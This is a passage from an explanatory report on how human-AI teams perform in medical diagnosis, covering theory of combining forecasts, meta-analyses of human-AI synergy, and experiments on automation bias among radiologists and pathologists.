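The rule fails because a probability that is correct on its own can be badly wrong once the other partner's opinion is known. The AI's 83% is right on average, but whenever the doctor gives the same patient 20%, the patient is healthy. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) calls one partner's forecast *cross-calibrated* with the other's if it stays correct when the cases are subdivided by what the other partner reported. The doctor's 20% in the table also lacks this property, because the patients who receive it fall into a group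 with no disease and a group in which everyone has it when the AI's forecasts divide them.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not imply that averaging usually fails. It also assumes two possible answers, equal weight for every error, and a fixed rule that uses only the probabilities. If the score is the squared error of the probabilities instead of the number of wrong answers, averaging never does worse than the weaker partner. A doctor who responds to a disagreement by looking at the scan again or ordering another test uses information that the theorem leaves out.

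Peng and colleagues identify several ways to get a guarantee. In one, one partner makes the decisions and the other overrides only errors it is certain about. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the overriding partner may be right less often than that when the two disagree. An AI that catches a report naming the wrong leg comes closer to the required certainty than one that offers a second opinion on a faint shadow.

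Independent errors also help. In Condorcet's jury theorem, if three jurors err independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But a doctor and an AI looking at the same image may not err independently.

The most practical solution is to learn from past cases how the person's and the AI's judgments relate. Someone who had seen enough patients like those in the table would know that a split of 20% and 83% means a healthy patient. A rule fitted to all six combinations would classify all 100 patients correctly. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes such a method, which estimates the correlation between human and machine judgments from data. However, somebody has to collect cases with both opinions and the true diagnosis, and may have to do so again after a software update.

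Another option is to train the AI to account for what the human knows. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) proves that even the best way of combining the human's and the AI's outputs can lose some of the human's knowledge. The combination can preserve that knowledge if the AI's probabilities are correct within groups defined by both the human's information and the AI's.

### Partners who are good at different kinds of case

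A doctor may be better at assessing patients with an unusual history, and an AI better at detecting faint patterns in an image. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) analyse such teams in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. They divide cases into kinds and assume that, for each kind, the team's average error lies between the human's and the AI's. The team can still beat both overall if it relies more on the better partner for each kind.

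In their example, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. There are two equally common kinds of patient, and the numbers are average errors in grades:

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Weight on doctor | Team |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kind 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Kind 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The team's error of 0.45 is lower than both partners' averages, although for each kind of patient one partner alone would have done better. If the partners' strengths differ less, the same weights no longer let the team beat both averages. With doctor errors of 1.00 and 0.50 and AI errors of 0.35 and 0.65, the averages are still 0.75 and 0.50, but the team's error is 0.53. If the team also gives more weight to the weaker partner for each kind of patient, with 90% on the doctor for kind 1 and 10% for kind 2, its error rises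 to 0.79, worse than either partner's average.

Donahue and colleagues prove exactly when a team beats an AI that is better than the human on average. The covariance, across kinds of case, between the weight on the human and the human's advantage must exceed the AI's average advantage multiplied by the average weight on the human. In the table, the covariance is 0.175 and the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the team beats the AI. With the more similar partners, the covariance falls to 0.10, so the team does not.

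The team therefore cannot beat both partners if it gives them the same weights for every kind of case, or if one partner is at least as good as the other for every kind. Beating both also has a consequence for fairness, because at least one kind of patient then gains nothing compared with the unaided doctor. In the table, the error for kind 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46.

This result differs from the signal formula, in which a human who was weaker throughout could still help, because it depends on the assumption that the team's error on each kind of case stays between the two partners' errors. That assumption is reasonable when a doctor follows one opinion or averages the two. It fails when the doctor and the AI have different evidence about the same patient and the team combines it, as when the AI reads the scan and the doctor knows the patient's symptoms. So a doctor may still help even when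 the AI outperforms doctors on every kind of scan.

### Giving the human only the cases the AI is unsure about

Under the keep-and-correct formula, teams are at the greatest disadvantage when a person reviews every case, because the person could then overturn any of the AI's right answers. *Delegation* avoids this by using a rule fixed in advance to send each case to the AI, to a human, or to a human with AI. Vara's certified mode for clearly normal mammograms is an example.

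Suppose an AI has high confidence scores on 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 690 of them right. It has low scores on the other 300 and would get 210 right, for a total of 900. If people decide those 300 cases instead and get 240 right, the total rises to 930. The people only have to beat the AI's 70% accuracy on the cases they decide, and they can't overturn any of its 690 right answers.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI assistance for people who fact-checked only the items on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. Without help, they were right on 71.3% of the items that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong, so human and AI errors still overlapped somewhat. One form of assistance raised the first figure to 79.3%. The second rose to 64.0%, but that change was not statistically significant. Other forms of assistance helped more when the AI was right but did more harm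 when it was wrong, and produced no overall gain.

Delegation depends on the AI having low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. In the example with 1,000 cases, nobody reviews the 10 errors the AI made with high confidence. If those include the most dangerous cases, 930 right answers may be worse for patients than 900.

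## What pooled experiments show about human-AI combinations

A human-AI team can in principle outperform both the human and the AI working alone, which is called synergy, but only experiments can show how often real teams do. The largest collection of evidence on synergy is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pools the results of many experiments.

In July 2023, the researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed citations to and from the papers they selected. A paper qualified only if it measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, and reported enough statistics to compare them. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these described 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several kinds of AI advice or used several measures of performance, so the pool contains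 370 results.

The experiments scored performance in different units, such as accuracy or quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose 20 people working alone average 70%, 20 others working with an AI average 76%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The gain is half a standard deviation, so g is 0.5, or 0.49 after the correction. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the same gain would give a g of about 1. Hedges' g therefore measures a gain relative to the differences among people, and converting it into a number of missed tumours requires knowing those differences.

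### How the result depends on the stronger partner

On average, the human-AI teams did better than humans alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.39 to −0.07). Here and in the table, positive numbers mean the team did better.

| Results included | Number | Team against the better of the two | Team against humans alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
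| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

(When the human is better alone, both columns make the same comparison. The two numbers differ slightly because a separate statistical model produced each column.)

On average, human-AI teams showed augmentation but not synergy. They did show synergy when the human was the stronger partner, but they fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger. In those cases, teams scored 0.74 above humans alone and 0.54 below the AI alone, so by a rough calculation people captured a little under 60% of the AI's advantage. The overall average for synergy (−0.23) is negative largely because the AI was stronger in two-thirds of the results. With equal numbers in each group, the gains and losses would almost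 cancel out.

Human-AI teams scored somewhat higher than AI alone on average (+0.30), although the interval of −0.03 to 0.62 just includes zero. This average combines large gains over weaker AIs (+2.20) with losses to stronger ones (−0.53). MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) summarized the result loosely when it reported that the teams did not surpass AI working alone.

The experiments with fake hotel reviews and bird pictures illustrate the split. The AI was 73% accurate at both tasks. It was more accurate than the humans on the reviews, and the human-AI team scored between the two. The humans were more accurate than the AI on the bird pictures, where the team did better than either alone.

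By the keep-and-correct formula, people spoiled four more of the AI's right answers than they corrected wrong answers for every 100 hotel reviews. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. The AI made only 27 errors per 100 birds, so people must have corrected at least 63% of those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits both experiments, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

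### Decisions and creative work

In a *decision task*, such as diagnosing a patient, people choose from a fixed set of options or give a number. In a *creation task*, such as summarizing a social media post, they produce something open-ended. Teams did worse than their better member on decision tasks. They did better on average on creation tasks, but there were only 34 results and the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) included zero. The evidence that teams did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks is stronger than the evidence that they outperformed their better member on creation tasks.

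Results also varied among decision tasks. The average effect was −0.53 for yes-or-no questions, −0.81 for numerical estimates, and +0.11 for choices among categories, though the last is not clearly different from zero. Deciding whether to recall a woman after a mammogram resembles the yes-or-no questions, while naming a skin condition from a list resembles the choices among categories. But the groups also differed in their participants and AI systems, so the type of answer may not have caused the gap.

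Vaccaro and colleagues think human-AI combinations do better on creation tasks because these tasks mix work that needs human insight with routine work that an AI does well, such as filling in the standard parts of a document. But in most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose the final answer.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. These assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their feedback. In another, an AI classified the images for which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI. In the third, people edited AI-written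 summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone. Three experiments are too few to establish that dividing the work produces synergy, and their pooled average of +0.22 is not statistically different from zero.

### How often teams do worse than both partners

A team can also score below both of its members, so that the hospital would have done better with either one alone. The supplement to the meta-analysis sorts 315 decision results that used accuracy as the measure, and its counts put a limit on how common this is:

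| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Team beat both | 140 | 44% |
| Team beat the AI but not the human | 25 | 8% |
| Team did worse than the AI | 150 | 48% |

Teams that did worse than both members are all in the last row, so they make up at most 48% of these results. Their true share is probably much lower, because that row also contains every team that beat the human but not the AI. Across the whole pool, teams beat the *worse* of their two members by a wide margin on average (g = 1.14).

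Arithmetic suggests why such failures should be uncommon. In the earlier example, a human with 800 right answers and an AI with 900 disagree on 260 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases if their errors are independent. A team that keeps every shared answer falls below the human's 800 only if it settles fewer than 80 of those disagreements correctly, when tossing a coin would settle about 130 correctly. The risk is greater when the partners are equally good. If each gets 800 right, they disagree on 320 cases, and the team does worse than both if it settles fewer than half of these correctly.

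The table also shows that 44% of these teams achieved synergy, so synergy was not rare even though the average was below zero.

### Limits of the pooled experiments

The experiments' results differ so much that their average is a poor forecast for any one product. Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation among the 370 results. The underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average.

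Most of the AI systems were also weak by current standards. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the pooled results may not apply to current systems, because the experiments mostly predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. In 65 of the 370 results, the researchers simulated the AI's advice instead of using a working system.

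The participants and settings were also often unlike those in a hospital. Crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, supplied 164 of the results. The average was the same for experts and non-experts (−0.23), but the interval for experts was wider and included zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The pool therefore contains little evidence about filters, second readers or other arrangements in which the AI does more than advise.

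Comparing a team with "the better of the two" is also a demanding test, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose a human and an AI are both truly 75% accurate, and an experiment measures each with a typical error of three points. The higher of the two measured scores will average 76.7%, because choosing the higher score favors whichever partner was luckier. A team that is also truly 75% accurate will then appear, on average, 1.7 points worse than its better member. This bias is largest when the partners are close in accuracy, so it cannot explain why some teams do much worse than an AI that is far more accurate than its human partner.

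By contrast, the estimated improvement over humans alone, +0.64, may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such an improvement were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

One of the paper's referees raised a different objection, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare errors with severe consequences, which barely affect an average score. The researchers agreed, and added to the paper that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person catches such errors. This is a good reason not to remove clinicians on the basis of −0.54 alone, but it depends on evidence that people do catch these errors, which average accuracy can't provide.

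### Feedback and learning

People may also have used the AI badly because they had no chance to learn its strengths and weaknesses during the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed all 74 papers to examine this. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. All the results came from laboratory or online settings.

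Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers during the experiment. Those studies supplied 98 of the 370 results, and their average synergy was +0.12, compared with −0.17 for the rest. The evidence for a difference is tentative because the interval around the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69, which includes zero.

The difference between experiments with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its advice. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback with a possible gain (+0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). This difference may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations. A person who never learns which answers were right has little way to tell a good explanation from a plausible bad one.

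None of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not, so something else about the ten studies could account for the difference. The gain with explanations also depends on just 24 results. Some further support comes from three studies with case-by-case data, in which Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to learn from.

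Clinicians often lack such feedback. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not find out for a year or more, if ever. The experiments without feedback may therefore underestimate what people can learn to do with an AI, while still resembling the conditions in which many clinicians use one.

### What to expect from stronger AI

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents searched the literature, selected the studies and extracted the numbers. As of October 26, 2026, it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier pool. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever was better, the human alone or the AI alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

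The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because the other studies did not measure the AI's performance alone. More than 90% of this literature therefore cannot show whether the human improved on the AI's work. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the estimate to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Synergy was higher when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, which agrees with the three earlier experiments on dividing the work.

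The newer result makes it less likely that the lack of synergy is confined to old classifiers. It does not show that teams have got worse since the first meta-analysis, because the intervals around −0.23 and −0.35 overlap and the tasks were different.

AI has improved greatly since most of the pooled experiments, so it now outperforms humans on more tasks. If the earlier pattern still holds, teams should improve more on unaided humans, because the gain was +0.74 when the AI was stronger than the human and +0.40 when it was weaker. Teams should also fall short of the AI alone more often. That would strengthen the case for giving clinicians an AI but make it harder to justify the clinician's involvement by average accuracy.

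This is an inference, because the split compares different experiments instead of following the same people and cases as the AI improves. Experiments with a stronger AI may also have had harder tasks for people, less capable participants or poorer displays. Two other patterns in the 2024 data suggest the opposite. Average synergy was −0.59 with simple models but −0.02 with deep learning, the more modern technique. It also rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. These patterns also come from comparing different experiments, so they have the same weakness. A direct test would keep the people, the cases and the display fixed and change only the AI's accuracy.

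## What wrong AI suggestions do to radiologists and pathologists

An average score doesn't show the effect of bad advice separately. Researchers isolate that effect by inserting errors into the AI's output, or by choosing cases that a real AI got wrong, and seeing what clinicians decide.

Clinicians can make the same two kinds of error as the pilots Mosier and Skitka studied. An *error of commission* is following a wrong flag, and an *error of omission* is missing something because the software did not flag it. Some systems label every case, so a tumour the AI missed is labelled "normal". In this report, a clinician who also misses that tumour has made an error of omission. Further tests will usually expose a false flag, but a patient whose cancer nobody noticed is sent home without further tests.

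### Mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw each image with a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggested grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

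| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls probably overstate the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare the results with those of radiologists reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, radiologists would have scored below 80% on them anyway. A rating that is one grade off also counts as wrong, even when both grades mean that the woman needs no further tests. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

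Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they read the same images with commercial software that outlined suspicious regions and scored them. The researchers included many cases that the software had got wrong, rather than inventing errors. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

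On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. But on the 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These women's images evidently looked suspicious to people too, since unaided readers wrongly recalled about four in five of them.

The software's low scores may have reassured readers who were already worried and helped them to dismiss its flags. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the software drew three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

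All the readers worked without AI first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second session. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, which would also have happened if readers had become less willing to recall women by the second session.

Alberdi and colleagues found a similar effect on missed cancers with older software. They gave mammograms to two separate groups of readers, one using the software and one working without it. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers using it said that cancer was present, compared with 46% of those without it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) includes this comparison and reports a similar test on chest X-rays.

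### Chest X-rays and brain scans

Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. For each image, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three of the sessions, a sham AI labelled every image "normal" or "abnormal", and the experimenter read the label aloud. The researchers planted 12 errors by labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal.

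They also told the radiologists in one session that the AI's result would not be saved, and in two others that it would be kept on file. In one of those two, a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the label was "abnormal".

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
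| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

(The "No AI" row covers the same 12 images without a label.)

Both kinds of error rose sharply. False flags were harmful here, unlike in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, perhaps because the sham AI gave a definite verdict instead of a score that could indicate uncertainty.

The differences among the three AI sessions are less certain. The researchers dropped one radiologist who had partly seen through the deception, which left 20 readings of the planted misses and 40 of the planted false flags in each session, so deleting the result prevented about one missed cancer and two false alarms. Only the drop in false alarms was statistically significant. The box session always came last, so practice might explain its lower miss rate.

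*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of false flags from commercial software that looks for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without the software. Ten of the scans had at least one false flag. When the radiologists used the software, they had to look at its marks before the original images.

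Three of the nine readers were trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Without AI, they rated the wrongly flagged spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they did so in 7, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these spots rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly normal" rating 19 times both with and without AI.

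The trainees also gained the most from AI. They found every aneurysm with it, compared with 69% without it. A hospital that withheld the software from trainees to protect them from false flags would lose that improvement.

### Pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue, increasingly on digital slides. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, tested an AI that distinguishes the two most common types of primary liver cancer. The type affects treatment because doctors widely accept liver transplants for one but often rule them out for the other. Eleven pathologists each diagnosed 80 slides twice, once with the AI and once without, at least two weeks apart.

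Their accuracy was 89.8% without the AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This small change combines two large, opposite effects. Using the AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the AI was right, and cut them to about a quarter of what they were without it when the AI was wrong. The AI's own accuracy was 84.2%, and none of its errors were planted for the study.

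*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) also used mistakes an AI made on its own. Eight pathologists read 115 slides of larynx biopsies with and without an AI that gave a diagnosis and a confidence score. Across 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, they missed the cancer about 54 times unaided and 35 times with the AI.

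In 19 of those 35 misses, the AI had missed the cancer too. In five readings, the pathologist had found the cancer without the AI. The AI had given low confidence scores to all the slides where it misled pathologists in this way, but less experienced pathologists still followed it. By contrast, when the AI wrongly called three precancerous lesions invasive cancer, the pathologists corrected all three, although it had given two of them high confidence scores. As in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers handled the AI's false alarms better than its misses.

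Some pathology tasks require an estimate instead of a diagnosis. Many genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour cells, so pathologists judge by eye what percentage of the cells are cancerous. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated this percentage in 20 images, first unaided and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real system and was highly accurate on about half the images.

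AI advice can bring experts' estimates closer to the truth on average while putting more of them on the wrong side of a threshold. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But direct DNA sequencing, a common test, requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and gave up a right answer in 38.

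Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. The denominator includes estimates for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI is wrong must be higher. But experts' estimates also vary from day to day, and without a second unaided round, we can't know how many of the 38 would have gone from right to wrong without the AI.

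A larger experiment shows how much this distinction can matter. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of those. Counting all 93 as automation bias would probably overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and only 12 changed from right to wrong.

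Even so, the AI's wrong answers strongly influenced the pathologists. Unaided, they had been right in at most 39 of the 120 readings: the 12 that changed and the 27 that did not match the AI's answer. They therefore gave up at least 30% of their correct diagnoses in these readings. The harm was small because they rarely saw a wrong answer. Over the whole experiment, 477 readings went from wrong without AI to right with it.

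### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One explanation is that AI shortens the search. Taib and colleagues used cameras to track where readers looked. On cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, down from 0.47 without AI. On images with false flags, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

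These recordings can explain at most part of the fall in sensitivity, although *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* presents them as the explanation. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of the missed tumours and decided that they were harmless.

A narrower search can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and were better at detecting cancer. Hall (2025) reports that the study's 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and their AUC rose by 4%, with no difference in reading time. Looking mainly at the areas the AI marks saves effort when the tumour is in one of them, but a tumour elsewhere gets less attention.

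*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts moved their estimates about halfway to the AI's on average. An expert who had estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would typically end up near 30%, crossing the 25% line. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is as good as the expert and has independent evidence, but the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, though less far.

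Explanations may weaken both anchoring and automation bias. The website Human-AI Coevolution summarises a simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. In cases with deliberately misleading AI output, automation bias occurred 36% of the time and anchoring 34%. Both fell to about 17% when the AI also highlighted the image areas behind its output. Pesapane recommends the simpler precaution of forming a reading before opening the AI's output. That should reduce anchoring, but none of the experiments described here compared this order with opening the AI's output first.

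AI can also shift the threshold at which a reader calls an image suspicious. The clearest evidence comes from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Three Swedish radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, with the usual double reading and consensus discussion. They read them first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

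| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists were much more willing to recall women than the original radiologists had been, probably because they noticed how common cancer was in the set. The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and seeing its output moved the radiologists towards that threshold. After seeing it, the first reader withdrew 66 suspicions and added two, and the second withdrew 102 and added four. Both deferred to the AI more often on subtle signs, such as distorted tissue, than on calcium deposits.

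As a result, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also raised 53 false alarms instead of 124. In the signal detection model, their threshold changed, but their sensitivity index also rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, which means they became better at telling women with cancer from healthy women. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer.

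*Time pressure* makes people rely on the AI more. Under the countdown, the experts in the tumour-cell experiment moved 54% of the way to the AI's estimate, compared with 48% without the countdown. Each condition had 19 harmful changes, but the resulting estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, this comparison is only suggestive. A 10-second countdown is also a crude imitation of a hospital, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, as Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*.

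Finally, clinicians may *fear a recorded disagreement*. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to be ill, the file will show that the software was right. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that this fear caused the extra false alarms when radiologists believed the AI's result would stay on file. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that flags also unsettle the doctors who order the scans, so a radiologist who disagrees with a flag has to justify the disagreement. This fear could explain errors of commission, but it explains omissions less well, because a radiologist who investigates something the AI did not flag takes little legal risk.

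Radiologists also defer to wrong opinions from other radiologists. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which four radiologists acted as second readers and saw a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI than if it came from a radiologist. Ordinary double reading therefore has a similar weakness when second readers can see the first reader's opinion, and a fair comparison would count the errors that human colleagues pass on to each other.

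### How much experience helps

Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists correctly read more than twice as many of the cases with misleading AI suggestions as inexperienced radiologists did. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts with more years in the field shifted their estimates less towards the AI's. On the larynx slides, specialists who missed a cancer tended to call it high-grade precancer, a less dangerous mistake than calling it nearly normal.

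But experience protects only partly. Very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong, and Kiani and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions lowered pathologists' accuracy at every level of experience. The readers whose sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% had a median of 14 years' practice.

Experience seems to protect better against false flags than against missed disease. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. In the aneurysm experiment, only the trainees changed their ratings significantly in response to false flags. This is probably because a flag directs experts to a specific spot, where they can recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel, but nothing directs them to a tumour the AI has missed.

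Experts' confidence is also not a reliable warning sign of a wrong suggestion. In the tumour-cell experiment, the experts felt more confident in their estimates with the AI than without it, and they relied on the AI more when they felt more confident.

### The net effect at a realistic error rate

These experiments can be criticized because the AI was wrong too often. Its output was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms used by Dratsch and colleagues and 47% of those used by Taib and colleagues, compared with about 2% of the lung pathology readings. The experiments measure the effect of wrong advice. Estimating the overall effect of AI advice also requires accounting for how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

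The liver-cancer experiment supplies the numbers for a rough calculation. Suppose that unaided pathologists diagnose 90% of slides correctly, so the odds of a right diagnosis are 9 to 1. When the AI is right, the odds rise by a factor of 4.289 to 38.6 to 1, or 97.5%, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. When the AI is wrong, they fall by a factor of 0.253 to about 2.3 to 1, or 69.5%, a loss of 20.5 points. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of the slides, the net change in percentage points is

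(1 − e) × 7.5 − e × 20.5

| Share of slides on which the AI is wrong | Extra right diagnoses per 1,000 slides |
|---|---:|
| 30% (as in Dratsch and colleagues' test set) | −9 |
| 15.8% (the liver-cancer AI) | +31 |
| 2.3% (the lung AI) | +68 |

A wrong suggestion does almost three times as much harm as a right one does good, so the AI helps overall only if it is wrong on fewer than about 27% of slides. The same pathologists would therefore appear to do worse with AI assistance in an experiment with 30% planted errors, but better with the real liver-cancer AI.

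The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that pathologists find the slides the AI gets wrong no harder than the others. If unaided pathologists are right on only 80% of those slides and about 92% of the rest, the same odds ratios give a gain of only about 4 correct diagnoses per 1,000 for the liver-cancer AI. The actual gain was 14 in 880, or 16 per 1,000. The calculation also counts every error equally.

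The objection is weaker for missed cancers. The relevant figure is the share of cancers that the AI misses, which is much higher than its error rate among all patients when most of them are healthy. Taib and colleagues used a set in which the software missed 35% of the cancers. In the Swedish experiment, software from the same company, set for ordinary screening, missed 118 of 379 cancers (31%), although some of those may not have been visible yet. If the AI misses 31% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, their sensitivity on the cancers it flags has to rise by about 15 points to keep overall sensitivity the same. Such a gain is possible. Sánchez contrasts the reader experiments with a large randomized Swedish trial in which screening with AI support found more cancers than ordinary double reading.

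Frequent planted errors can also make each error look less harmful than it would be in practice. Readers who see a wrong suggestion in every third case have a reason to stay alert, while those who see one in 40 cases may stop checking. Both Dratsch and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used warm-up cases with only correct suggestions, which offset this effect to an unknown degree.

Real error rates can also be high. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and radiography students advice from an AI that had done well on its original test images. The AI was wrong on nine of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital (43%), well above the break-even point in the calculation. The breast radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good system may overlook a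 change in its performance after a software update.

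## Why assisted radiologists can do worse than the AI alone

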